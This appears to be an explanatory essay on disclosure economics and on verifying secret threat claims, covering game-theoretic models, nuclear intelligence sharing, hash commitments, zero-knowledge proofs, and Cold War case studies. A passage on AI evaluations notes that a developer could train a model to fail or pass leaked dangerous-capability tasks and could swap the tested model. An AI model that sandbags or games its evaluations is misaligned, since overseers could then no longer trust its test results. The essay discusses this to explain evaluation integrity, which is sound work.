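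The accounting scholar Ronald Dye built the standard model of this problem in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). He wanted to explain why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change a firm's share price without affecting its future earnings.

To apply his model to the example, let *p* be the probability that the claimant has evidence. A claimant with evidence shows it if the severity is above some level *T* and hides it otherwise. When the severity is *T*, the claimant must be indifferent between showing the evidence, which earns it *T*, and staying silent, which earns it the average severity among all silent claimants.

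There are two groups of silent claimants. Those with no evidence make up 1 − *p* of all claimants and have an average severity of 50. Those hiding evidence make up *p* × *T*/100 and have an average severity of *T*/2. This gives:

*T* = [(1 − *p*) × 50 + *p* × (*T*/100) × (*T*/2)] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p* × *T*/100]

Multiplying out and collecting terms leaves a quadratic equation:

*pT*² + 200(1 − *p*)*T* − 10,000(1 − *p*) = 0

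Its positive solution is *T* = 100*s* ÷ (1 + *s*), where *s* is the square root of 1 − *p*.

| Probability that the claimant has evidence | Hides severities below | Share of silent claimants that are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41.4 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 24.0 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9.1 | 90% |

When the responder thinks there is a 50% chance that the claimant has evidence (*p* = 0.5), it concedes 41.4 to a silent claimant. Claimants hiding evidence gain, because the dangers they face have an average severity of only 20.7, while claimants with no evidence lose on average, because the dangers they face average 50. Even when the responder is 99% sure that the claimant has evidence, a few claimants gain by hiding it.

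A responder can also be too suspicious of a silent claimant. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith's Stanford lecture notes, cites a result by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer that no pattern of hiding makes the average severity among silent claimants lower than it is in equilibrium. So if *p* is 0.5, a responder that cuts its estimate to 20 after hearing nothing has gone too low, whatever pattern of hiding it suspects.

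These figures apply to a claimant that wants the danger to seem severe, perhaps because it is asking for money to deal with it. A company that wants permission to sell a product would rather the danger seemed harmless, so by symmetry it hides evidence of severities above 58.6 when *p* is 0.5 and above 76.0 when *p* is 0.9. At *p* = 0.9, the responder should therefore estimate a severity of 24 if a claimant seeking aid is silent, and 76 if a company seeking permission is silent.

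A responder can get the claimant to hide less by finding out whether it ran a test, even without seeing the result. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye modelled the sale of a firm to investors who might discover whether it had received any information. The more likely they were to discover this, the less the firm withheld.

Guttman and Kremer (2024) studied a manager who must decide whether to disclose before seeing outside news about the firm, which may be real or fake. If the news is more likely to be accurate when the manager is informed, no single cut-off separates the results the manager shows from those it hides. The manager always hides the worst results and always shows the best, but shows middling ones only some of the time.

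### Showing the evidence may be expensive

Proof can be expensive to prepare, and it can help a competitor or an enemy. Robert Verrecchia, another accounting scholar, showed in 1983 that a fixed cost of disclosure also stops unravelling. The higher the cost, the better the news must be before a firm will release it, as Richardson (2001) explains in *Discretionary Disclosure*.

Suppose the claimant certainly has evidence, but showing it lowers the claimant's payoff by 10. If claimants below *T* stay silent, the responder concedes *T*/2 to them. A claimant at *T* must be indifferent between showing its evidence and staying silent, so *T* − 10 = *T*/2, and *T* = 20. If showing evidence lowered the payoff by 15, *T* would rise to 30. If it lowered the payoff by 50 or more, no claimant would show anything.

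Claimants hide results more often when the test is imprecise. Suppose a result moves the responder's estimate only half as far from the average of 50 as a precise result would, so the estimate stays between 25 and 75. If showing the result still costs 10, the claimant hides any result below 40, rather than below 20. Richarson attributes the general finding to later work by Verrecchia, who found that firms disclose more readily when their information is more precise, because withholding it hurts them more.

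The claimant might prefer to give up the option of showing its evidence. In the example with a cost of 10, it shows evidence 80% of the time and so loses 8 on average. The responder's estimates are right on average, so the average concession is 50 with or without disclosure. The claimant would therefore gain 8 on average by committing, before it learns the severity, never to disclose. The responder would be worse off because it could no longer match its concession to the danger.

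Evidence from business fits parts of this theory. Smith's notes describe studies in which companies blacked out parts of contracts they had to file with the US securities regulator. In other studies he describes, managers on calls with investors refused to answer questions about sums of money, places and times. The managers clearly had this information, so the cost of disclosure explains their silence better than ignorance does. Smith thinks Dye's model fits drug trials better, because investors don't know when the results will arrive.

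But managers also publish bad news more often than these models can explain. Smith suggests they may want a reputation for openness or fear being sued for keeping quiet. Verrecchia (2001) was himself cautious about the theory, describing the literature in *Essays on Disclosure* as a collection of highly stylised models that each examine a small piece of the problem.

Verrecchia's 1983 model is commonly criticized for assuming that disclosure costs the same whatever the news is. When the news is about a danger, the harm from disclosing it would often depend on the danger. Proving that a building has a weak lock does little harm, but proving that anyone can open a bank's vault may require revealing the method. The second case is a disclosure dilemma, in which showing the proof would damage the secret, source or safety that the claimant must protect.

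Suppose showing evidence reduces a claimant's payoff by 60 if the severity is above 80, and by nothing otherwise. A claimant with a severity of 90 would net only 30 by showing its evidence. In equilibrium, all claimants above 80 and below about 43 stay silent, and the responder concedes 43 to both groups. Only claimants in the middle show their evidence, so the responder never sees proof of the most severe dangers and concedes less than half of what those dangers would justify.

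### Forgery and hidden motives

Milgrom suggested that a seller might be unable to misreport because the buyer can watch a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. In Grossman's example, a seller guarantees a diamond's weight in writing and must take the diamond back if an independent party finds that it weighs less. Like any penalty for a false claim, a guarantee works only if someone can check the claim later.

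Evidence can still be useful when some claimants can forge it. In the running example, suppose every claimant facing a severe danger has proof, and a fraction *f* of those facing a mild danger can forge it convincingly. After seeing proof, the responder believes the danger is severe with probability 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8*f*). This is above the 0.3 it needs to concede as long as *f* is below about 0.58. If every claimant could forge proof, showing it would be cheap talk and would leave the responder's belief at 0.2.

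Doubts about the claimant's motives can prevent unravelling even when the evidence is genuine, free to show and certain to exist. On the earlier scale from 0 to 100, suppose half of claimants want the danger to seem severe and half want it to seem harmless, and the responder cannot tell which kind it faces. In equilibrium, the responder estimates a silent claimant's danger at 50. Claimants who want to seem severe hide anything below 50, and those who want to seem harmless hide anything above it. Half of all claimants therefore stay silent, and the responder learns nothing about the danger from their silence.

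A single claimant can also have mixed motives. A company might want a danger to seem serious enough to attract public money but not so serious that the government shuts it down. According to Smith, Alfred Wagenhofer studied a similar problem in 1990, in which good news about a firm makes another party more likely to do something that harms it. He found equilibria in which the firm discloses only moderate values.

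### Showing one test out of many

A claimant can mislead a responder with genuine evidence by choosing which results to show. Suppose each test of a product gives an alarming result half the time if the danger is severe and 5% of the time if it is mild. The probability of severe danger is 0.2, as before, and the test results are independent.

If the claimant runs one test and gets an alarming result, the belief that the danger is severe should rise to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.04), or about 0.71. If the claimant instead runs 20 tests and shows only one, its chance of having at least one alarming result to show is almost 100% when the danger is severe and about 64% when it is mild. An alarming result should then raise the belief only to about 0.28, below the 0.3 needed for a concession.

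A responder that wrongly believed there had been only one test would concede about 71% of the time and lose 21.4 on average, more than the 20 it would lose by ignoring the evidence. Yet the full set of results would be very informative, because a severe danger would produce about ten alarming results and a mild danger only about one.

A claimant that wants to seem harmless can also choose which test results to show. If it ran only one test, a clean result should lower the belief that the danger is severe from 0.2 to about 0.12. That belief should barely change if the claimant picked the result from 20 tests, because even a severely dangerous product would almost certainly pass at least one.

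Milgrom studied a seller who has a fixed number of observations but can report only some of them, because the buyer cannot take in any more. He found an equilibrium in which the seller reports the most favourable ones. The buyer expects this and assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. The buyer is therefore not misled, but learns less than he would from all the data.

This buyer knows how many observations exist. Milgrom's full-disclosure result similarly assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He recognised that this was extreme and suggested that later models could make the number of observations random and impossible to verify.

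Suppose half of claimants run one test and half run 20, and the responder cannot tell which. An alarming result should then raise its belief that the threat is real to about 0.35, so it concedes. A claimant that ran 20 tests benefits from this uncertainty, because it would get nothing if the responder knew. A responder that sees a striking result should ask how many other tests the claimant ran and what the results were. If the claimant had to register every test with an outsider beforehand, it could not so easily hide the ones that showed nothing alarming. However, rules that force disclosure can also affect whether the claimant runs tests at all.

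### Do people treat silence as bad news?

Unravelling works only if responders are sceptical enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* with a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. The researchers also asked senders and receivers about their beliefs, which helped explain their behaviour.

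Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, at least without repeated feedback. How much a sender withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and these expectations were accurate on average, which suggests that senders did not withhold information simply because they misunderstood the game.

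A minority of trusting responders can make silence worthwhile. In the example with severities from 0 to 100, suppose all claimants have evidence that is free to show, but a quarter of responders treat silence as uninformative and concede 50. A claimant that cannot tell which kind of responder it faces hides any severity below 20. Sceptical responders concede only 10 to a silent claimant, but the average concession is 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10 = 20, so a claimant with severity 20 does equally well by showing its evidence or staying silent.

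The dependence on feedback matters outside the laboratory because a regulator may never find out what a silent company was hiding, which would leave it little chance to learn from its own mistakes. Professional regulators may still be more suspicious than experimental subjects, but the experiment did not test them.

### "We have proof, but we cannot share it"

A claimant sometimes says it has proof but must keep it secret. This can be true, as when Japan had to keep secret its plan for beating Russia in 1904. But the statement is cheap talk, since a claimant with no proof could say the same.

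The effect on belief depends on how often a claimant with real proof would be unable to show it. Let *e* be that probability, and suppose that in the running example every claimant facing a severe danger has proof. Those that can show it do so. As before, *h* is the probability that a claimant is honest, and opportunists facing a mild danger always say that they have secret proof. By Bayes' rule:

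P(severe, given a claim of secret proof) = 0.2*e* ÷ (0.2*e* + 0.8 × (1 − *h*))

| Chance that real proof would have to stay secret | Belief if no claimants are honest | Belief if half are honest | Belief if 80% are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The top row contains the same beliefs that an ordinary warning would produce if nobody mentioned proof. A perfect excuse for not showing evidence therefore spares the claimant suspicion, but makes its claim no more credible than an ordinary warning. With a weaker excuse, the responder should believe the claimant less than if proof had never been a possibility.

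A claim of secret proof should raise the responder's belief above its starting point of 0.2 only if a claimant with real proof is more likely to need secrecy (*e*) than a claimant facing a mild danger is to lie (1 − *h*). If the excuse for secrecy is so poor that *e* is below 1 − *h*, the claim should make the responder less worried than before. If half of claimants are honest, the responder should concede only when *e* is above about 0.86.

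These calculations assume that opportunists are as willing to invent secret proof as to exaggerate a danger. If they think a lie about proof is more likely to be exposed, fewer of them will tell it, and the claim deserves more belief. But more of them will tell the lie if it often succeeds.

The responder can often judge a claimant's excuse for withholding proof without seeing the proof. Suppose a company says that its test results would teach criminals how to carry out an attack. That is a good reason to withhold the method, but not the number of tests, their dates or the name of the person in charge. If the company refuses to reveal these as well, the responder should give the excuse less weight. The responder can also ask whether the company has published similar details when they helped its case, and whether others in the same position reveal more.

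If secrecy is necessary mainly for the worst dangers, confirming that a claimant needs it also shows that the danger is probably severe. In the earlier example, where showing evidence costs 60 only if the severity is above 80, the responder concedes 43 to a silent claimant because it cannot tell the most severe cases from the mild ones. If it could confirm that a claimant faced that cost, it would know that the severity was above 80 and concede 90. Claimants with a severity below 43 could no longer pass as severe cases by staying silent, so they would have to show their evidence. But a claimant may be unable to prove that it needs secrecy without revealing the secret. The responder would then need a way to have the proof checked without seeing it.

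## How can a secret claim be checked without giving the secret away?

A claimant with proof may lose more by publishing it than it would gain from the concession it seeks. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States revealed photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which greatly strengthened President Kennedy's support at home and showed that the Soviet Union had broken a pledge. In March 1963, a CIA memo warned that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future", and the agency's director wrote that the publicity had impaired American intelligence collection.

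Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* uses this case to illustrate the disclosure dilemma. As they define it, the dilemma exists only if publishing a secret would help its holder, for example by exposing a rule-breaker, but also lead others to change their behaviour in ways that hurt the holder. A government that learns of a phone tap will change how it communicates, and a firm that learns a rival's costs can undercut that rival. If the secret is out of date, or nobody else could use it, the claimant can simply publish it.

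Carnegie and Carson argue that publishing a conclusion without the sensitive details often fails because the details are what make the claim useful. A prosecutor, for example, cannot indict someone based on a summary. Outsiders also suspect manipulation, because the party publishing the conclusion usually has a stake in the outcome. In a trade dispute over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to reveal its firms' input costs, saying that competitors would benefit. The European Union could not tell whether this was the real reason or whether the figures would have proved the case against South Korea.

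Showing the evidence only to close allies protects it better but may persuade too few governments. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a secret nuclear programme, but need votes from Ghana and Estonia on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

### A trusted intermediary

The claimant can instead show its evidence to an intermediary that keeps the details secret and reports a conclusion. Carnegie and Carson describe an intermediary that restricts the evidence to a few staff, has its experts compare it with other sources, and publishes its findings, perhaps as a redacted version of a fuller report. Such an intermediary examines evidence, unlike the mediators that Fey and Ramsay found may add nothing because they rely on what each side tells them.

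An intermediary can be useful even if it sometimes leaks. In the running example, a concession is worth 30 to the claimant. Suppose the claimant would lose 60 by publishing its proof, so it would never publish. If the intermediary leaks one secret in ten, showing it the proof carries an average loss of 6, and the claimant still gains 24. The claimant would use the intermediary as long as the chance of a leak was below one half. One official told Carnegie and Carson that his organisation's members expected a few states to be able to break into some of its computer systems, but still found the system useful because it kept everyone else out.

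A check can still help the responder if the intermediary makes some mistakes. If the intermediary confirms every true claim and one false claim in five, the responder concedes 36% of the time and loses 10.8 on average. This is more than the 6 it would lose with a perfect check, but much less than the 20 it would lose by never conceding.

The intermediary's report proves that someone other than the claimant has looked at the evidence and found it convincing. The responder still has to trust that the intermediary is competent and has no reason of its own to raise the alarm, unlike the inspector who always recommends precautions.

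Less trust is needed if the intermediary can use the secret evidence as a tip. For example, inspectors who receive secret satellite images of a suspected nuclear plant can visit the site and publish what they find without revealing the images. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) points out that intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of cheating, while international inspectors can visit sites because states regard them as legitimate. Acton considers intelligence sharing risky for both agencies and inspectors but critical to verifying arms control agreements.

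### What happened when the IAEA learned to keep secrets

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested their theory with new data on intelligence that states gave the IAEA and an analysis of all cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

Carnegie and Carson attribute both changes to the stronger protection, but other things changed around the same time. They say the end of the Cold War made the IAEA's reforms politically possible. It could also have made governments more willing to share intelligence, or less interested in building nuclear weapons. The IAEA also had a new reason to seek outside help after the 1991 Gulf War, when it emerged that Iraq had hidden a huge weapons programme from the agency's inspectors.

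The researchers try to control for such influences and report a similar pattern at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Governments disclosed more commercially sensitive information after the WTO improved its confidentiality rules, and trade grew in the sectors where such information is most common. The end of the Cold War is a less likely explanation here because the WTO was not founded until 1995. The evidence that protecting information encourages sharing is more convincing than the evidence that it reduces the number of nuclear facilities, because that number depends on many decisions outside the agency's control.

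An intermediary that relies on secret evidence also risks its own reputation. After someone leaked the Associated Press a graph held by the IAEA, a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment think tank (2012) warned that the agency would seriously damage its credibility if it did not vet such material rigorously and handle it carefully.

States that supply the evidence gain influence because they choose what to share. Carnegie and Carson expect them to report their rivals and protect their friends. Other states cannot easily detect this selective reporting because they don't know what evidence the suppliers are holding back.

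Suppose each country has a 20% chance of running a secret nuclear programme, and one well-informed state would detect half of such programmes. If this state reports every rival it catches but never reports its allies, its silence about a rival lowers the probability of a secret programme to about 11%, while its silence about an ally leaves it at 20%. An intermediary agency that relies on this state's reports might confirm only true ones and still investigate only the state's rivals. A responder should therefore ask who supplied the agency's evidence, as well as whether each finding is correct.

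Some governments refuse to use an intermediary even when they support its work. In the mid-1990s, the United States helped establish and fund a tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, but it withheld intelligence linking senior leaders to atrocities. The lead prosecutor complained that the lack of evidence would prevent indictments. Carnegie and Carson note that often only intelligence agencies could help investigators locate mass graves or show who had given specific orders.

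### When the conclusion itself does damage

Revealing a claim can cause harm even if its source stays secret. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicising violations of a rule can lead to more of them. States that learn violations are more common than they thought may expect less disgrace for committing one. They may also break the rule to defend themselves, as when a country starts a nuclear programme because it has learned that its neighbour has one.

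Suppose an enforcer loses 50 for each country that builds nuclear weapons, and it discovers that country A is secretly building them. If the enforcer keeps quiet, A continues and the enforcer loses 50. If it publishes the evidence, international pressure may make A stop, but if A continues, its neighbour B will build weapons too and the enforcer will lose 100. The enforcer should publish only if A is more likely than not to stop.

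Carnegie and Carson found in declassified American documents that US leaders hid other countries' nuclear violations when they thought a programme was irreversible and would lead more states to break the rules. Otherwise they shared what they knew to reassure other states and organise punishment. Concealment may have kept some countries from reacting to particular programmes, but if it becomes common, states can lose confidence that anyone is enforcing the rules.

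An informed party may therefore stay silent because the news is very bad, rather than to get a better deal. To interpret that silence, a responder would need to know whether the party had evidence and whether it thought the danger could still be stopped.

### Publishing a hash now and the document later

A claimant that needs secrecy only for a while can publish a cryptographic commitment. It runs a document through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. With a good hash function, changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover a document from its hash or to find a second document with the same hash. The claimant publishes the hash now and the document later. Anyone can repeat the calculation to check that they match.

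In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic used hashes to support its claims about software flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so publishing the details would have been irresponsible. Because withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify, they published hashes of documents describing several flaws and attacks, including ways to break into web browsers and bypass a smartphone's lock screen. They promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software.

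A hash shows that the claimant had a particular file by the time the hash appeared, but not that the contents are true or important. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files "could be empty". If a responder must decide before the document comes out, the hash helps only by making a false claim riskier, since the claim would be easier to expose later.

The hash of a short or predictable document can reveal its contents. If a claimant publishes the hash of a file containing only the word "severe" or "mild", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. The claimant can prevent this by adding a long string of random characters to the file before hashing it.

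Commitments can also mislead if the claimant chooses which ones to open. Someone could write down all 1,024 possible results of ten coin tosses, publish a hash of each, and later open only the correct one. Anyone who had not seen the other 1,023 hashes would think this was a remarkable prediction. A claimant should therefore publish a complete list of its commitments and explain any it never opens.

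Anthropic now keeps such a list, a public ledger that had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). If it abandons a commitment, it leaves the entry in place and marks it as withdrawn. But the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than when it calculated or published the hash. To prove when a hash existed, an outsider needs a copy of the ledger saved at the time.

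Anthropic also uses intermediaries to check what a hash cannot prove. It hired six security firms, which had reviewed 6,376 of the nearly 38,000 candidate flaws its models reported and confirmed 6,009 of those reviewed, or 94%. This is good evidence that most of the reviewed flaws are real, but Anthropic chose the firms, and about five-sixths of the candidates had not been reviewed.

The firms gave the same severity rating as Claude in 88% of the 1,868 cases that both had rated, but they agreed on only 170 (56%) of the 302 flaws that Claude had rated critical. Anthropic says the firms often give lower ratings because they take into account how each project judges severity. A responder who knew only that 94% of the findings were genuine could overestimate how many were critical.

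The software's maintainers can also check a flaw, because they receive the details privately and can try to reproduce it. By November, Anthropic knew of repairs to 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported to maintainers. It considers repairs a more reliable measure than the firms' confirmations, although repairs take much longer.

### Proving a claim without revealing the evidence

Some secrets can never be published, but a zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to her again and asks whether he did. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.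 So 20 correct answers in a row convince him that the colours differ, without telling him which ball is red.

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a similar procedure for nuclear disarmament in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. An inspector wants to confirm that a country is dismantling real warheads, but the country does not want to reveal their design. The inspector therefore compares each warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

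A machine sends neutrons through each object into a set of detectors. The number reaching each detector would reveal something about the design, so the country preloads each detector with a secret count, chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total.

Suppose 300 neutrons would reach one detector through a genuine warhead and 450 through a fake. An honest country loads that detector with 700, so a genuine warhead produces a total of 1,000. A dishonest country might prepare a second set of detectors for the fake and load the corresponding detector with 550, so the fake also produces 1,000. The table shows the totals.

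| | Detector loaded with 700 | Detector loaded with 550 |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine warhead | 1,000 | 850 |
| Fake warhead | 1,150 | 1,000 |

The inspector decides at random which set of detectors to use with which object. If both objects are genuine and the country has loaded both sets honestly, every total is 1,000 and the inspector learns nothing about the design. A country that has prepared one set for a fake has a 50% chance of being caught in each test, so its chance of passing ten independent tests is about one in a thousand.

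Neutron counts vary by chance, so the inspector needs enough neutrons to detect a small difference. The 2014 proposal relied on computer simulations, but a team including Goldston and Glaser later built a working version and used it to compare non-nuclear test objects.

A match shows that the two objects affect the neutrons in the same way, but the reference warhead could still be fake, and the country could have other warheads hidden elsewhere. The inspector could make a fake less likely by choosing the reference warhead at random from missiles already in service, but would need another method to look for hidden warheads.

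Researchers have also developed zero-knowledge proofs for AI test results. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), by Tobin South and colleagues, describes how a developer could prove that a model achieved a stated score without revealing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer first commits to a fixed set of weights, then produces a proof that a model with those weights gave the reported answers. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model, which is a serious obstacle for the largest models.

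Secure hardware is an alternative that needs less computation. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner cannot normally inspect, and then sign a statement identifying the program. Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype for *Attestable Audits* (2025) and used it to test a version of Meta's Llama model. Anyone relying on the signed statement has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has found a way to break the processor's protections.

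With either method, a developer could prove that a particular model scored 70 out of 100 on a particular test. The responder would still not know whether the test was a good measure of danger, or whether the developer had run 20 tests and reported only one. The developer might also have trained the model to do badly on the test. The score also wouldn't prove anything about the model customers use unless the developer proved that it was the model tested.

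### The evaluator has secrets too

The proofs South and colleagues describe use public test questions, which is a problem if the developer could prepare its model for them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, argue that outside testing of AI systems must protect the evaluator's secrets as well as the developer's. They define a mutual privacy problem as one where each side needs information that the other wants to keep private.

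A developer may want to keep its model's weights secret because they are expensive to produce and a thief could misuse them. It may also want to hide its training methods from competitors and the details of its safeguards from people who might try to get around them. But evaluators may need some of this information to interpret their results, and they may also need a version of the model without safeguards to test the limits of what it can do.

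Evaluators have good reasons to hide their questions. Suppose a model can complete 60 of 100 dangerous tasks, and its developer obtains half of the tasks in advance. The developer could make the model seem safer by training it to fail those 50, which would reduce its score to about 30, or make it seem more powerful by training it to pass them all, which would raise its score to about 80. Some tests also contain information that malicious people could use, such as details of cyberattacks.

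An evaluator who must send test questions to a model on the developer's computers will find it difficult to hide them, because the developer can record them. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why the group behind ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions rather than its fully private set. Bucknall and colleagues also found that existing arrangements for outside testing rarely consider the evaluator's privacy. Secure hardware could help if neither side can see what the other has loaded into it. Schnabl and colleagues designed their system for a developer and an evaluator who do not trust each other.

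Some privacy conflicts are easier to solve. An evaluator needs to know that the model it tested is the one the developer later releases, but the developer may worry that a detailed description would reveal how the model works. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number that reveals nothing else about it. A developer could still attach the number to a different model, but a hash of the weights would expose the swap if a trusted party or secure hardware could check it.

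Secret tests also require the developer and the public to trust the evaluator, which might have chosen its questions to produce a particular result. An evaluator could publish a hash of its questions and scoring rules before the test, then release them when it no longer needs them. Outsiders could then check that it had not changed the questions after seeing the model's answers, and judge whether the test had been fair. If the questions were too dangerous ever to publish, someone else would have to examine them in confidence.

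## What happened when states pressed secret threat claims?

Governments have often asked others to act on evidence they would not fully reveal. In a few famous cases, archives, inspections or later events have shown how accurate the claim was. The questions for each case are what the government said and showed, what it asked for and got, and how much of its claim was true.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. The belief drew on secret forecasts by American intelligence agencies. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), the agencies judged in December 1957 that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, an early 1960 estimate that the State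 Department has since published, still forecast 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* lowered the estimate of current launchers to between 10 and 25. The journalist Fred Kaplan puts the true number at four in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

The agencies had monitored Soviet test flights and knew that the missile worked. But Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, admitted in a draft briefing of February 1961 that the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". He wrote that the agencies gave numbers only because the weapon was so important, and would have preferred to give none.

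The forecasters also reasoned that the Soviet Union might have missile bases they had not found, since they could not yet watch most of the country. This was sensible, but it made the forecast hard to disprove. In April 1960, a group of analysts from several agencies reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site, according to a history released by the U.S. Defense Department. The official forecast for mid-1961 was still much the same at the November election.

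The armed services disagreed in ways that matched their interests. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, predicted that the Soviets would have 640 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1963, while the majority predicted 350 to 450. The Army often argued for lower figures. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* notes that the Air Force gained from high estimates, but that its motives are hard to establish.

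The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He later told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. His bluff was cheap talk, but American analysts had seen the tests and the satellites and expected a hostile state to build as many missiles as it could.

The estimates were secret, so voters could not check politicians' claims about them. Senator John F. Kennedy told the Senate that the country was facing "a gap on which we are gambling with our survival", as Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* reported in 1961. President Eisenhower replied in his final message to Congress that the missile gap showed every sign of being a fiction.

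Two months after taking office, Kennedy (1961) asked for an extra $650 million in military spending for the coming year in his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*. He wanted to expand the planned fleet of Polaris missile submarines from 19 to 29 and double the capacity to produce Minuteman ICBMs. He argued that the country needed weapons that could survive a surprise attack, which would have been true with far fewer Soviet missiles, so the missile gap cannot explain the whole request. He also described the extra production capacity as insurance against uncertainty about what other countries could do, and the intelligence agencies did not sharply reduce that uncertainty until the autumn. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, later told him privately that the gap had been a "myth" created by "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon". Kennedy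 joked that he had helped spread it.

### Photographs of missiles in Cuba

On 10 October 1962, the Republican senator Kenneth Keating told the Senate that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba. He would not name his sources, and congressional elections were a month away, so the Kennedy administration had reason to suspect his motives. On 14 October, Kennedy's national security adviser said on television that there was no evidence of such missiles. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the sites that same day.

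Kennedy then made much the same claim as Keating, but supported it with photographs. His envoys took them to the leaders of Britain, France and West Germany. On 25 October, Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, displayed enlargements in the Security Council. Outsiders still had some reason for doubt, because eighteen months earlier Stevenson had shown the UN a photograph of an aircraft supposedly flown by a Cuban defector, unaware that it was a disguised CIA plane. This time the evidence was genuine, and it came from several flights over several sites.

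The United States wanted other governments to support a naval blockade of Cuba, and it wanted the Soviet Union to remove its missiles from the island. Photographs of the missiles helped mainly with the first aim. The Organization of American States backed the blockade, and the main European allies stood by Kennedy. Moscow already knew where its missiles were, so it could learn from the photographs only that Washington knew too. Soviet leaders still had to judge whether Kennedy would fight. He had publicly warned in September against putting such missiles in Cuba, which exposed him to audience costs if he backed down, and he had now sent warships.

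Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. The United States made these concessions even though it had proof of the missiles in Cuba.

The central claim was true, but the photographs did not reveal the whole danger. American officials thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were around 40,000. They also did not know for certain whether nuclear warheads had arrived. Decades later, Soviet officials disclosed that warheads had been there, including some for short-range weapons that could have been used against an invading army.

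### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998, journalists reported that American intelligence had found a possible nuclear installation under construction at Kumchang-ri, in North Korea. A secret reactor there would have broken the 1994 Agreed Framework, in which North Korea had promised to freeze its nuclear programme. Workers had dug out vast amounts of soil, and some observers thought that nearby dams and a pipeline would cool a reactor, according to the NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. A South Korean opposition politician claimed that North Korea would soon have enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons every year, according to FAS's *Kumchangni*.

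The United States asked to see inside the suspected nuclear site and warned that a refusal would threaten the 1994 agreement. North Korea denied that the site was nuclear and demanded $300 million for access. In March 1999 it agreed to a visit, and the United States announced a new aid project at the same time. The GAO's *U.S. Bilateral Food Assistance to North Korea Had Mixed Results* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the project as 100,000 tons of American food, plus seed potatoes from a group of charities.

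American officials denied compensating North Korea for access, but the Arms Control Association reported that they linked food to access when speaking anonymously. Sources also differ on the amount of food. The GAO cites a congressional research report that the deal included at least 500,000 tons, while NTI says North Korea received 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million, after the inspection. Some of this food might have come without the deal, because North Korea was suffering a famine and the United States had already pledged 500,000 tons in 1998, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* notes.

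Fourteen Americans visited the Kumchang-ni site in North Korea in May 1999. They spent two days measuring and filming the tunnels along a route they chose themselves. Almost all the tunnels were bare rock, and there was no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment (Rubin 1999, *US Verdict on North Korean Facility*). The American government concluded that the site was the wrong size and shape for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for extracting plutonium from used fuel, though large changes could make it suitable. A second team found the tunnels unchanged a year later (Reeker 2000, *Second Kumchang-Ni Site Visit Completed*).

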